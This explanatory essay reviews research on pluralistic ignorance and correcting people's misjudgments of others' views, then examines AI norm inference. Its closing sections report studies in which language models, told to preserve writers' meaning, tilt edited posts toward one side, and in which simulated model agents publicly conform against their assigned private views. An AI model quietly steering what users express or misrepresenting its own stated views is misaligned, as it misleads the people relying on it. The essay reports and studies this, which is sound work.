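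Between 89% and 95% of the men accepted each task, but few did any of them. Before the experiment, the researchers asked about a single day, on which 12% of the men had looked after a child, about 1% had collected firewood and almost none had washed clothes. The men's estimates of one another's views were fairly accurate. They guessed that 80% accepted collecting firewood, when 91% did, and the gaps for child care and laundry were smaller. For each task, about half or more of the men guessed that everyone accepted it. Misjudging other men's views can therefore explain only a small part of why so few men did housework.

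The researchers then counted out the chips in front of half the men, so each man learned the result and knew the others had too. Within a week, they asked the men's wives who had done which chores in the past 24 hours. An earlier draft, McCullough, McGavock and colleagues' *Experimental Effects of Updating Husbands' Beliefs on Participation in Women's Household Work* (2022), gives the results by task. Taking the three tasks together, men who had seen the count were 3.5 percentage points more likely to have done one. Among men who had underestimated acceptance of collecting firewood, those who saw the count were 11 percentage points more likely to have collected it. The count had no clear effect on child care or laundry.

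The 2025 draft is inconsistent about which chores changed. According to its abstract, men did more child care and laundry, and the increase in child care lasted a year. But in its results section, nearly all of the first week's effect is still attributed to firewood. A graph suggests that child care increased mainly among men who had already guessed about right. McGavock and colleagues think these men responded because they now knew that others had heard the result. That is plausible, but until the researchers settle which chores changed, the study is only modest evidence that correcting a misjudgment gets men to do more at home.

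#### Messages that did not work

Some similar programs have failed, although most of them gave people a different kind of information. Cameron and colleagues cite two studies in India in which telling families about job opportunities for women or the benefits of women's work changed attitudes very little. In Pakistan, parents became more positive about their daughters working in large garment factories after a two-hour lecture on how safe the factories were. None of these programs told families what their neighbors thought, so they do not test whether correcting pluralistic ignorance works. But they show that people can have other reasons to keep women at home, and that facts about the job sometimes matter more.

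A British experiment that McGavock and colleagues describe came closer to changing beliefs about a norm. Alexia Delfino showed potential applicants for social work a photograph of a male social worker. Those who saw it thought more men did the job, but no more men applied, so beliefs about this descriptive norm were evidently not what was keeping men away.

### Where there is little to correct

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can free them to act on their own views, but this leads to change only if those views favor it. In rural India, *Male Social Status and Women's Work* (2018) found that the perceived social penalty for a woman's work falls on her husband, which is similar to the assumption behind the Saudi experiment. But wives were also less likely to take jobs if their husbands opposed women's work. Telling such a husband that his neighbors are more tolerant than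 he thinks may make him worry less about gossip, but it gives him no new reason to want his wife to work.

Iversen and colleagues questioned men and women from 903 households in 50 villages in northwestern Bangladesh, and found that approval of a wife's work varied with the kind of work. More than nine in ten approved of her earning money at home, but only 45% of the women and 41% of the men approved of her working outside the home, for instance in a garment factory. Approval was lower for running a business outside the home, and lowest for selling fish in the market, which only 17% of the men accepted for their wives. The researchers suggest that people object less to work that women do in the company of other women.

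The contrast with Saudi Arabia may come partly from the wording of the questions. The Bangladeshi men answered questions about their own wives, while the Saudi men answered about women in general, and a man may support a right that he hopes his wife will not use. The answers about fish selling also show that a single question about "work outside the home" can hide differences between jobs. If a village approved of factory jobs but rejected market trading, a published average would mislead people about both.

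The villagers also tended to err in the opposite direction from the Saudis. Each person guessed the most common answer among other men and women in the village. About half the men guessed that other men would approve of a wife working outside the home, although only 41% approved themselves. This difference is not a perception gap in the usual sense, because the men guessed an answer and not a percentage. Opponents, who were the majority, mostly judged their village correctly. The errors came mainly from supporters who thought that others shared their view, which is called false consensus. These supporters would learn from an honest announcement of the results that they were outnumbered.

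In a separate survey of about 3,500 households in these districts, Iversen and colleagues found that in 2021, 52% of women and 37% of men favored women working full time in fish farming. By 2023, support had fallen by more than 10 points among women and by 5 to 10 points among men, even though both groups had become more willing to let women own fishponds. A campaign that began in 2023 with the 2021 figures would have told villagers that women's work had more support than it did.

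## When telling people the truth changes behavior

A correction tells people what members of their group actually think, but it changes their behavior only if they complete four steps. They must believe the figure, then revise their view of the people whose opinions matter to them, then expect less disapproval for breaking the norm, and finally want to break it and be able to. If 70% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 24% (0.7⁴) complete all four.

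The first step fails when a figure contradicts what people see around them, as it did for the heavy drinkers who doubted their colleges' posters. The second can fail because the wrong person hears the figure. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, husbands and wives both overestimated their community's opposition to women working for pay, but according to the World Bank, only the husbands' beliefs were related to whether the women worked. In extended households, a mother-in-law often has a say too, so telling a young wife what her village thinks may change nothing.

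At the third step, someone can learn that his neighbors privately agree with him and still expect them to criticize him, because people who reluctantly follow a norm sometimes enforce it. Even a person who no longer fears criticism may have other reasons not to act. For example, many Saudi men who saw the chart still chose a gift card over a job service for their wives.

### Beliefs move more easily than behavior

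Most corrections change what people believe about others. In all but one of the papers Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, the treatment moved beliefs in the intended direction. (The exception was a program that taught Zambian girls to negotiate. Afterward, parents rated their daughters' abilities lower relative to those of the girls' classmates.) Beliefs moved at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies and did not overshoot it in any.

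Six studies used stories, training or direct experience instead of statistics, and these methods produced three of the five largest changes in belief. In one study, students took part in a stress-management program meant to convince them that mental health problems were more common on campus than they thought. These methods had the clearest advantage when researchers measured beliefs later, perhaps because people remember a story better than a percentage. But the studies also differed in subject and length, and none randomly assigned people to get either a story or a statistic on the same subject.

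To compare effects on behavior, Bursztyn and Yang used a measure called the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = 100 × (share who act with the information − share who act without it) / (share who were not already acting)

This version of the rate assumes that everyone in one group received the information and nobody in the other did. If 20% of people sign a petition without the information and 28% sign with it, the information persuaded 8 of every 80 people who would not otherwise have signed, a rate of 10%.

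The rates ranged from 0% to 50%, and about a third were above 10%, which is high compared with other attempts to persuade people. But nearly all of these high rates came from studies that measured behavior, or sometimes only intentions, right after the treatment. Many studies that measured the effects later found them close to zero.

People may forget the correction, or they may remember it and find their habits hard to change. Bursztyn and Yang also suggest that people can replace one reason with another. A man who dislikes immigrants and learns that they commit less crime than he thought may instead object that they take jobs. The comparison doesn't prove that effects fade, however, because the studies with longer follow-ups more often concerned politics, where behavior may be harder to change. Few studies measured the same behavior both immediately and later.

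### Americans' support for diversity

In *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think*, Isenberg and Brauer measured how much Americans underestimate this support, then tried to correct the misjudgment. In their first study, 1,001 American adults said whether they agreed with 15 statements, including one that racial diversity benefits the country, and guessed how many Americans would agree. On average, 82% agreed with a statement, but participants guessed that only 55% would. A second study of 997 people found almost the same gap.

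In a third study, of 2,010 people, the gap was only 13 percentage points. That study used six of the statements and a more detailed answer scale. Half the people in the first study were Democrats, so its figure for actual support was probably too high for the country as a whole. The third study used quotas for political affiliation, which makes its smaller gap more believable.

Isenberg and Brauer also checked whether people underestimate agreement with any statement. They gave another 497 people five statements in favor of diversity and five against it. Participants underestimated agreement with the favorable statements by 25 points but overestimated agreement with the hostile ones by 19, so they were not always guessing low. However, most participants agreed with the favorable statements and few with the hostile ones, so a tendency to guess toward the middle of the scale would produce the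 same pattern.

The results for single statements are better evidence against that explanation. Isenberg lists them in a 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion*.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| I would pay 1% more in taxes for scholarships for minority students who need them | 54% | 33% |
| White people do not deserve the amount of criticism they get from other racial groups | 31% | 44% |

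A pull toward any single number would bring the two guesses closer together but not reverse their order. But participants thought the less popular statement was the more popular one. Some of them may have exaggerated their willingness to pay taxes, but otherwise this looks like a real mistake about other Americans.

In a study of 943 voters, Trump voters estimated other Trump voters' support for diversity almost correctly but underestimated Biden voters' support by 21 points. Biden voters underestimated one another's support by 19 points. Trump voters who see a national figure therefore learn mainly about Biden voters, whose approval they may not care about.

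Isenberg and Brauer tested a correction on 367 white adults in states that Biden won in 2020 and 356 in states that Trump won. Participants played a game in which they picked the false statement out of three and then saw the right answers. For some, all the answers came from polls showing that most Americans support diversity, while for others they were about life during the pandemic. In both sets of states, those who had seen the diversity polls scored higher on a combined measure of inclusiveness in what looked like a separate survey. The measure included valuing diversity at work and intending to confront discrimination.

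Isenberg's dissertation reports less encouraging results from an experiment that tested the same game with 839 white adults. The game cut the perception gap from 12.3 points to 5.6 and slightly raised participants' own support for diversity, from 3.94 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. But they were no more willing to confront discrimination. About 4% posted a message about inclusion on social media, compared with 5% of those who had not seen the polls. Those who had seen the polls gave 76% of a $1 bonus to a civil rights organization, compared with 72% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

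It is also unclear whether the corrected belief raised participants' own support. Isenberg concludes that it did, but her test of that effect found it indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.855). Reading nine favorable polls about diversity may instead have made the case for it more persuasive, or led participants to guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

### Mixed results on climate change

The clearest success among the climate corrections comes from the United States. Andre and colleagues found that correcting Americans' beliefs about one another made them more willing to act against climate change and more supportive of climate policies, especially among those who doubted that global warming was a threat. Participants had guessed that 61% of people thought citizens should try to fight climate change. According to The Nation (2025), those who learned that the true figure was 79% gave $16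 more to a climate charity.

A German experiment changed people's beliefs about others but almost nothing else. For *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (2026), Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues surveyed 2,801 people before the 2021 election and 2,019 of them again afterward. Half saw a page of real poll results, for example that 84% of Germans thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. Two weeks later, their estimates of public support for climate policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than those of people who hadn't seen the page. Among those who had given the lowest estimates of support for a carbon tax, the difference was 8 points. But the page did not change people's own views or their plans to fly less, switch to renewable energy or leave the car at home. It made some policies seem more likely to pass, but that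 effect had gone by the second survey.

The Germans had little underestimation to correct. Only 41% of those who had not seen the page supported a carbon tax, and the typical guess of public support was already 47%. On four of the five questions, the typical guess was slightly above actual support. The poll results came from other surveys with milder wording, so they made the public look more supportive than it was on Barnfield's own questions. This experiment is good evidence that estimates of others' support can rise for two weeks without changing anything else, but weaker evidence about what happens where people badly underestimate that support.

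In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (2026), Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite compared a private action with one that others can see. They told half of 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans that 66% of voters supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The average guess had been 61%. People who saw the figure closed about 87% of the gap between their guess and the true number, but they did not donate more. Out of $10, they gave an average of $1.97 to a group that lobbies for climate policies, compared with $2.19 among those who weren't shown the figure, a difference that could be due to chance.

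The information did make people more willing to talk. Participants named the lowest payment they would accept for a five-minute video call about climate policy with a member of their own party, and those who had seen the figure asked for less. This fits the idea that corrections mainly relieve a fear of speaking up. One weakness of the measure is that people may not follow through. The researchers invited one pair of participants to an actual call, and neither joined, although both had confirmed.

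Other recent studies have found little effect. Geiger and colleagues told people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots accept that humans cause climate change. The only sign of an effect was a slight increase in willingness to voice a similar opinion, and the true increase could have been zero. In five experiments with 5,081 people, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that corrections had some effect on whether people said they would donate but none on whether they did.

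The size of the mistake may explain part of the difference. Andre's participants guessed 18 points too low, Galdikiene's guessed only 5 points too low, and the Germans were on average about right. The message may matter too. Learning that most people think everyone should do something puts more pressure on a person than learning that most people accept a scientific finding.

### Telling people privately or together

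Suppose eight of the ten people in an office dislike its unpaid Saturday meetings, but each of the eight will stay home only if he expects at least five others to stay home too. A researcher privately emails each person in the office to say that eight of them dislike the meetings. Everyone now knows this, but each thinks he may be the only one who does. If each of the eight assumes the others still believe the meetings are popular, he expects them to come and so comes too. All eight then attend, even though they know most of their colleagues dislike the meetings.

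If the researcher announces the result aloud at a meeting, each person sees the others hear it, so he knows that they know, and that they know he knows. Game theorists call this common knowledge. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts are powerful because they create it. An announcement removes one good reason to expect that others won't act, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will stay home, since each person still has to trust the others to act.

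A public announcement may also weaken enforcement. A man who criticizes rule-breakers to prove his loyalty has less to gain once everyone knows that hardly anybody admires the rule. If his neighbors each learned this privately, he may not realize they know, and may keep criticizing rule-breakers to impress them.

Private information can be enough when a person can act without others doing the same. A Saudi husband could sign his wife up for the job service whatever the other men in the room did, and the chart had an effect even though only half of the men saw it. McGavock's team counted the Ethiopian men's votes in front of the group. They had no comparison group that learned the count privately, so they could not test whether it mattered that the men learned it together.

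In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019), the political scientist Eric Arias compared people in a rural Mexican community who heard a radio drama about violence against women privately with others who heard it in public. He found no evidence that private listening changed people's views. Public listening increased rejection of violence and support for equality, but it also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. The experiment supports Chwe's argument about publicity, but it did not directly test the effect of correcting people's beliefs about their neighbors' opinions, because the drama did not report those opinions.

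### When accurate figures do harm

Telling people the true average can lead those who already behave better than average to behave worse. In 2007 Wesley Schultz and colleagues told California households how much electricity they used compared with their neighbors. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. This increase, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to the notes for thrifty households to show that others approved of using less.

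Galdikiene and colleagues found a similar effect with opinions. The 890 participants who had underestimated support for the carbon tax gave no more after learning the truth, but the 624 who had overestimated it gave less. The researchers suggest that people accept a reason to keep their money more readily than a reason to give it away, and that nobody wants to contribute more than everyone else. Sending the true figure only to people who had guessed too low would avoid the problem, but it looks manipulative and can't be done with a public announcement.

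A correction can also free people to express views that a norm had usefully held back. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin describe an experiment run shortly before the 2016 presidential election, in which they offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organization on behalf of people in strongly Republican states. A little over half accepted when the choice was completely private, but only about a third did when they thought a researcher might later discuss it with them. This difference disappeared among people who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state.

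The news did not increase private donations, so it probably didn't make anyone more hostile to immigrants. It made people who already held the view less embarrassed about it. After Trump won the election, the difference disappeared even among people who had received no forecast. In another experiment, participants judged someone who had expressed a xenophobic view less harshly if the view was popular where he lived.

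The same process occurred among the husbands in Riyadh. Correcting misperceptions strengthens whichever view is more common than people think, whether or not it is the better one. If most of the Syracuse fraternity members had wanted to keep Black students out, an accurate poll would have strengthened the rule even though it was unfair.

Bursztyn and Yang ask whether governments should then sometimes encourage a false belief, such as that nearly everyone is tolerant, in the hope that it will come true. It might, because in the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, private attitudes drift toward the behavior people see around them, so a population that acts tolerant partly by mistake can become tolerant. But a government could use the same method to hide from citizens how many of them oppose it. And if people find out that it has invented one figure, they have good reason to distrust later ones.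 Declining to publicize a poll about prejudice is easier to defend than faking one, because it deceives nobody.

### Other ways to weaken a norm

In the threshold model described earlier, a person breaks a norm when what he gains (v) exceeds the penalty he expects. That penalty is k times the share of people he thinks endorse the norm (q). Correcting an overestimate of support lowers q. Other measures lower k or raise v, and they can work even where people have judged one another correctly.

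In the earlier example, an opponent with a v of 1 complied because he thought 70% of his group endorsed the norm and so expected a penalty of 1.4. Correcting his estimate lets him stop complying if he is wrong, but doesn't help if the share really is 70%. A law that halves the penalty to 0.7, perhaps by forbidding employers to fire dissenters, frees him in either case. The law is of little help if he fears gossip.

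Anonymity removes the social penalty for actions that people can take in private, such as voting. A secret ballot also produces an honest count, which can correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. But anonymity can't protect a woman who leaves the house for work every morning, because others can see her. Where anonymity does work, it protects people on every side, including those who want to donate secretly to an anti-immigration group.

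People who openly break a norm give others evidence that some of the group rejects it and reveal how severe the punishment is, but someone has to risk going first. India avoided relying on volunteers by reserving the leadership of a third of village councils, chosen at random, for women. The World Bank reports that after two election cycles with a female leader, the gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and daughters had narrowed by 20%, and the gap between boys' and girls' schooling had closed. These leaders may have changed what parents wanted as well as what they thought others would accept.

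Persuasion is the obvious choice where most people sincerely support the norm. In the Indian state of Haryana, adolescents who discussed gender equality in class over several years were still more supportive of it two years after the program ended, although the evidence that they behaved differently was weaker. Governments can also start by changing people's circumstances. In Madhya Pradesh, women who received their wages from a public work program in their own bank accounts, and were trained to use the accounts, took on more work, including for private employers. Three years later, they also thought their communities were more accepting of working women. Any of these efforts can provoke a backlash, and a program to prevent domestic violence in Rwanda had unintended harmful effects.

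Gavrilets and colleagues propose matching the method to the culture. In tight cultures, where fear of others' opinions holds people back, they recommend making dissent safer through anonymity or legal protection. In loose cultures, where old convictions are the main obstacle, they recommend changing attitudes by publicizing the benefits of the new norm. For cultures in between, they suggest combining this publicity with visible support from peers.

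The proposal is a sensible way to ask what is holding people back, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody has tested it by trying the same methods in tight and loose countries. The paper's summary also recommends sharing accurate information in loose cultures, which is different advice if the information is about other people's opinions rather than the norm's benefits. The obstacle can also vary between customs within a single country. In Riyadh, where the rules on women's work had long been strict, a chart of other men's opinions changed some husbands' decisions without any new protection for dissenters.

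## What AI systems infer when they learn norms from behavior

Researchers could find the misjudgments described so far only by asking people privately what they thought. AI systems often have no such answers to check against when they do norm inference, which means working out which rules a group follows or endorses from what its members do or write. Behavior can be very poor evidence of which rules people want, even though it is good evidence of which rules they follow.

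### Why compliance does not reveal support

Suppose a share p of a group endorses a norm. Endorsers comply with it at rate a, and opponents, who may fear disapproval, comply at rate b. Someone who watches the whole group sees an overall rate of compliance C:

C = pa + (1 − p)b

Rearranging the equation gives the share who endorse the norm:

p = (C − b) / (a − b)

In a group where 20% endorse the norm and always comply, and the other 80% oppose it but comply nine times out of ten, overall compliance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%. An observer who assumes that opponents never comply (b = 0) concludes that 92% of the group supports the norm. An AI system can make this inference, and Princeton students made much the same one when they saw classmates drinking happily at parties.

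The observer needs to know precisely how often opponents comply. If he puts b at 0.89 instead of 0.90, the formula gives 27% support, and if he puts it at 0.91, it gives 11%. A small error in b changes the estimate by about (1 − p)/(a − b) times as much, which in this group is eight times. This multiplier grows as opponents imitate supporters more closely. When a equals b, everyone complies at the same rate whatever they think, so the observer cannot estimate p from behavior.

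Watching more people doesn't solve the problem. After 1,000 observations, the margin of error for C is about 1.7 percentage points, which makes the margin for p 17 points even if the observer knows a and b exactly. A million observations would shrink the margin for p to about half a point, but the observer still couldn't learn b from them. If the observer knows only that supporters always comply, 92% compliance is consistent with any level of support from zero to 92%.

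A single observation of what people do in private can be more informative than a million observations of what they do in public. Schanck learned what some villagers thought of card games by playing with them in private. If opponents in this group comply only 10% of the time when nobody can find out, while supporters still always comply, overall compliance falls to 28%. An error of 0.01 in b then moves the estimate by less than 0.01.

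### Programs that infer norms

Several researchers have modeled norm inference with Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer gives each possible explanation a probability and adjusts it by how well the explanation predicts what happens. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, used this approach to describe how ordinary people infer norms. They gave 200 Americans a story about Bailey, who leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who sees this and may ask Bailey to return it. A similar story concerned littering. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted. They thought a norm was less likely when Bailey left the tray, but more likely again when Casey objected.

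Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how participants assumed a norm affects people's actions: directly, only by changing what people want, or in both ways. All three accounts predicted participants' judgments well, with average correlations between 0.91 and 0.94, and the one that allowed both routes did slightly best.

This framework can represent someone who complies with a norm without wanting to. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a diner wants to return his tray. Without a norm, diners who want to return their trays do so 80% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. Seeing the diner return his tray then raises the probability that he wanted to from 50% to 89%. If a norm raises those rates to 98% and 90%, seeing him return it raises the probability only to 52%. A program that reasoned this way would rightly learn little about people's wishes from their compliance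 with a norm.

But participants also made two assumptions that would be wrong if people disliked the norm. First, they thought people were more likely to want to return their trays if a norm existed, and the best-fitting account includes that link. This is reasonable for customs that people personally support, but it would mislead an observer of the Saudi husbands or the Princeton students. Second, participants took an objection like Casey's as a sign that the objector personally wanted the norm followed. In the wine experiment by Willer and colleagues, people who publicly marked down a dissenter preferred him when their grades were anonymous. A program that copied the participants' reasoning would mistake people who enforce a norm reluctantly for people who believe in it.

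Tan and Ong set descriptive norms aside because an observer can learn them by counting. They leave open how people infer what others approve of from what others do, and pluralistic ignorance arises in that inference.

Tan later worked with Ninell Oldenburg on artificial agents that learn norms and then follow them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) placed the agents in a simulated world where they pick apples near a river that slowly gets polluted. A learning agent considered 68 possible rules, such as a duty to clean the river once more than 30% of it is dirty. It watched three experienced agents who followed five of those rules, and it assumed that they pursued their own rewards within a set of shared rules. If an agent passed up apples with no other apparent reason, the learner therefore treated this as evidence of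 a rule against taking them.

Within 300 steps the learner had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, whereas earlier methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. It also doubted a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because farmers often failed to catch the cleaner they owed.

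These are mistakes about which rules the others followed, and the method does not infer which rules they wanted. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm as a rule that agents comply with at least a set proportion of the time. If that proportion is 90%, the disliked norm with 92% compliance correctly qualifies, because people do follow it. Knowing which rules people follow may be enough for a delivery robot choosing which side of a corridor to use, but it is not enough for a program that advises a manager on whether the staff want to keep their Saturday meetings.

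One of their other experiments comes closer to pluralistic ignorance. Three learners started without any rules and tried out possible ones. Each assumed that the others already knew the rules for certain, so it treated their guesses as knowledge. They eventually agreed on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the learners' assumption can be false, but they keep it because it makes learning far simpler. The resemblance to human groups is limited because the learners had no opinions about the rules that others could misjudge. The programmers had also given them a motive to obey whatever rules they believed existed.

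### When the majority's behavior does reveal its preferences

Behavior is sometimes more informative. People in a group may act alike because they copy one another or because they like the same things, and in 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the difficulty of telling which. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) studied this problem in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*. They asked 174 students in Germany to choose between pairs of paintings and between possible answers to factual questions. The students made most of their choices alone and the last few after seeing what five others had chosen. From the choices made alone, Dvorak and Fischbacher could predict what each student would have picked later without the others' influence.

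In their model, the odds that a person picks the option he prefers are

odds = odds if others were evenly split × (share he expects to pick it / share he expects to pick the other)^f

The exponent f measures how strongly a person follows others, and a value above 1 means that he copies a majority more than in proportion to its size. Suppose a villager would break a custom with odds of 3 to 1 if his neighbors were evenly split, but he expects only 20% of them to break it. If f is 0.5, his odds fall to 1.5 to 1, which still gives a 60% chance that he breaks the custom. If f is 2, his odds fall to 3 to 16, or a 16% chance. In the experiment, f averaged about 1.2 for paintings and 2.6 for factual questions when nothing else was at stake.

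Dvorak and Fischbacher then simulated the students continuing to observe one another for 100 rounds. The more popular option was usually the one the group preferred on average, because more people had leaned toward it initially and conformity added to its lead. An AI system that took the majority's choice as the majority's preference would therefore usually have been right.

A further set of simulations produced an exception. In these, one person in five had an extreme preference and the rest leaned weakly the other way. If people were conformists, the whole group could converge on the minority's choice. A custom with a few devoted defenders and many mild opponents fits that description, so the inference fails in the kind of group where pluralistic ignorance is most likely.

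Fear of punishment also made students conform more, at least when choosing paintings. In one version of the experiment, an outside participant looked at the choices and picked one student in each group to lose 10 euros. The majority's choice in the simulations still matched the group's average preference. But a favorite painting matters much less than a daughter's marriage or a job. The simulations also kept everyone's preferences fixed, but if a norm has outlasted its support, an observer would see the old majority's choice.

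### Learning norms from text

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Much of that text is public, so it shows what people were willing to write where others could read it. The formula for compliance also applies to this text, with public support in place of obedience, but text has the further problem that some people write nothing and others write a great deal.

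Suppose 20 members of a group of 100 endorse a norm, and each publishes five posts supporting it. Of the 80 opponents, 60 stay silent, 10 write one post supporting the norm to avoid trouble, and 10 write one post against it. Of the resulting 120 posts, 110 (92%) favor a norm that only 20% of the group wants. A model trained on these posts could greatly overestimate support for the norm, even if it reproduced the group's writing perfectly.

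*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that training data give too much weight to dominant languages, cultures and ideologies. Because models learn by predicting the next word, they also tend to favor common continuations over rare ones. If so, the 10 critical posts might influence what a model writes even less than their share of the text suggests.

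But people also write anonymous confessions, diaries and memoirs, and researchers publish the results of confidential surveys. A model trained on this material has some evidence of private opinion that someone watching a group in public lacks. Powdthavee and Geiger found that language models can predict how far people misjudge one another on climate action, so models can distinguish public impressions from private opinion. It is less clear when they will do so without being asked. The risk of mistaking public behavior for private opinion is probably greatest with a small group, such as a single office, whose members have left plenty of polite emails but no survey.

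### A possible feedback loop

Language models also write much of what people now read, so a model's mistake about a norm could reinforce itself. In the group with 92% compliance, 8 of the 100 members are openly breaking the norm at any time. Suppose a model estimates that 92% of the group supports the norm, and half of those 8 read this, become afraid to break it, and start to comply. Compliance rises to 96%, and a new model trained on the group's behavior estimates support at 96%, although private support is still 20%.

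Each step in this story is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. It is strongest on how models change what people see of one another's opinions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked nine language models to turn arguments into social media posts or to improve posts that people had written, on subjects such as gun control, abortion and atheism. They told the models to preserve the writer's meaning, but the edited posts still tended to lean further in one direction than the originals. One of Google's models, for example, made posts more favorable to feminism, whichever side the writer had taken.

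Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a feature of the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. They gave it 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and repeated each request five times. Grok's comments backed the writer's side about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion rights. The researchers traced most of this difference to one instruction X gave the model, to challenge "mainstream narratives". When they removed that instruction, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

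To see what such edits might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). In each round, everyone mixes his original opinion with his contacts' opinions as the AI presents them:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × contacts' average opinion as presented

opinion as presented = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ (lambda) is how stubborn people are, m is how faithfully the AI passes on an opinion, and ν (nu) is the position it pulls opinions toward. Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, λ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, and everyone has the same total influence. After one round of editing, the average appears to be 0.44. As people respond to the edited posts, their real opinions shift, and the average settles at about 0.476, while the average in the edited posts reaches 0.508. Members then see a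 group slightly in favor of the proposal when it is, on average, slightly against it.

In this example, the lasting shift in opinion is nearly twice the original distortion. In simulations on a map of real Twitter connections, with 60% of users relying on the AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times the original distortion. That figure depends on the assumption that these users accept every edit and that their contacts take the edited posts at face value. The experiments measured how models changed the posts, but the spread from person to person was calculated.

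There is also evidence that models influence the opinions of people who use them. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted the views they expressed, without noticing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examined what could happen when models then learn from those people in turn. In their mathematical model, each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own earlier opinion. Everybody therefore counts the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes confidently wrong whenever

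number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough, where 1 means trusting another's view as much as one's own. The result assumes that users never talk to one another and never discount the AI's answer for having come partly from them.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. After each of three updates, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Other changes at the time of an update could also have affected what people wrote about, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage.

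Even a clear fall in variety would not show that people had misjudged one another. A user may ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing his mind about anything, and these conversations don't show what he thinks his neighbors believe. The study by Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human participants whose beliefs about others could change. Neither study provides evidence on the most important question here, which is whether a model's output affects a person's estimate of what his group thinks.

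Research on people gives some support to the next step, in which that estimate changes behavior. In Riyadh, seeing a chart of others' opinions changed what men did, and false information could presumably have a similar effect. But the chart showed answers from the men's own session, and people may give less weight to a chatbot's general remark. The last step, in which the changed behavior makes the next model more mistaken, is still conjecture.

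### Simulated groups that hide their opinions

Researchers have also asked whether language models show something like pluralistic ignorance among themselves. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) reported simulated discussions in 100 invented situations, using eight models. Each group had 20 agents, all run by the same model. The instructions told 16 of them to privately oppose a policy and 4 to support it. In one situation, a homeowners' association wants to phase out gas-powered leaf blowers. Opponents worry about the expense, but the association's president and several prominent neighbors have praised the plan.

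The instructions also told opponents that most people seemed to support the policy, and told them to share their thoughts while fitting in. YS first asked each agent in private what it thought, then ran two rounds of group discussion. Between 64% and 94% of opponents, depending on the model, did not oppose the policy in public. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini conformed least, and Kimi-K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, conformed most. Agents conformed most in discussions of personal relationships and work and least in discussions of politics. They conformed about as much when a few people had mentioned the policy casually as when a chief executive had ordered it.

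One agent then announced that it had serious concerns and asked whether it was the only one. YS counted a cascade if public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points over the next two rounds. Cascades occurred in 48% of the discussions with GPT-4o, at most 26% with any other model, and none with Kimi.

#### Did the instructions cause the conformity?

An agent told to fit in may simply be following instructions. YS tested this by repeating the discussions after removing the statement that others seemed supportive, the goal of fitting in, or both.

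| Model | Conformity with full instructions | Conformity with neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% |

On average, conformity fell from 85% to 72%. Most of the fall came from removing the goal of fitting in, which lowered conformity by about 12 points on its own. Removing the statement about others lowered it by about 3. Llama's conformity fell by 40 points, but DeepSeek's rose by 10.

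YS concludes that conformity emerges from the discussion, not the instructions. The test shows that those two instructions were not the whole cause. But the remaining instructions still labeled each opponent's view a "private belief", which a model could read as a hint to keep it private. They also described who had endorsed the policy and told the four supporters to speak up for it. A stricter test would give each agent an opinion without calling it private and check whether the agent stated it.

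#### What counted as conforming

The scoring may also have counted ordinary caution as conformity. A program searched each public remark for words such as "harmful" or "good idea" and scored it from −1 for opposition to +1 for support. Any opponent who scored zero or higher counted as conforming, so an agent that asked a neutral question was treated the same as one that praised the policy. A person who takes no side in a meeting may be hiding his view, but he isn't publicly endorsing the policy.

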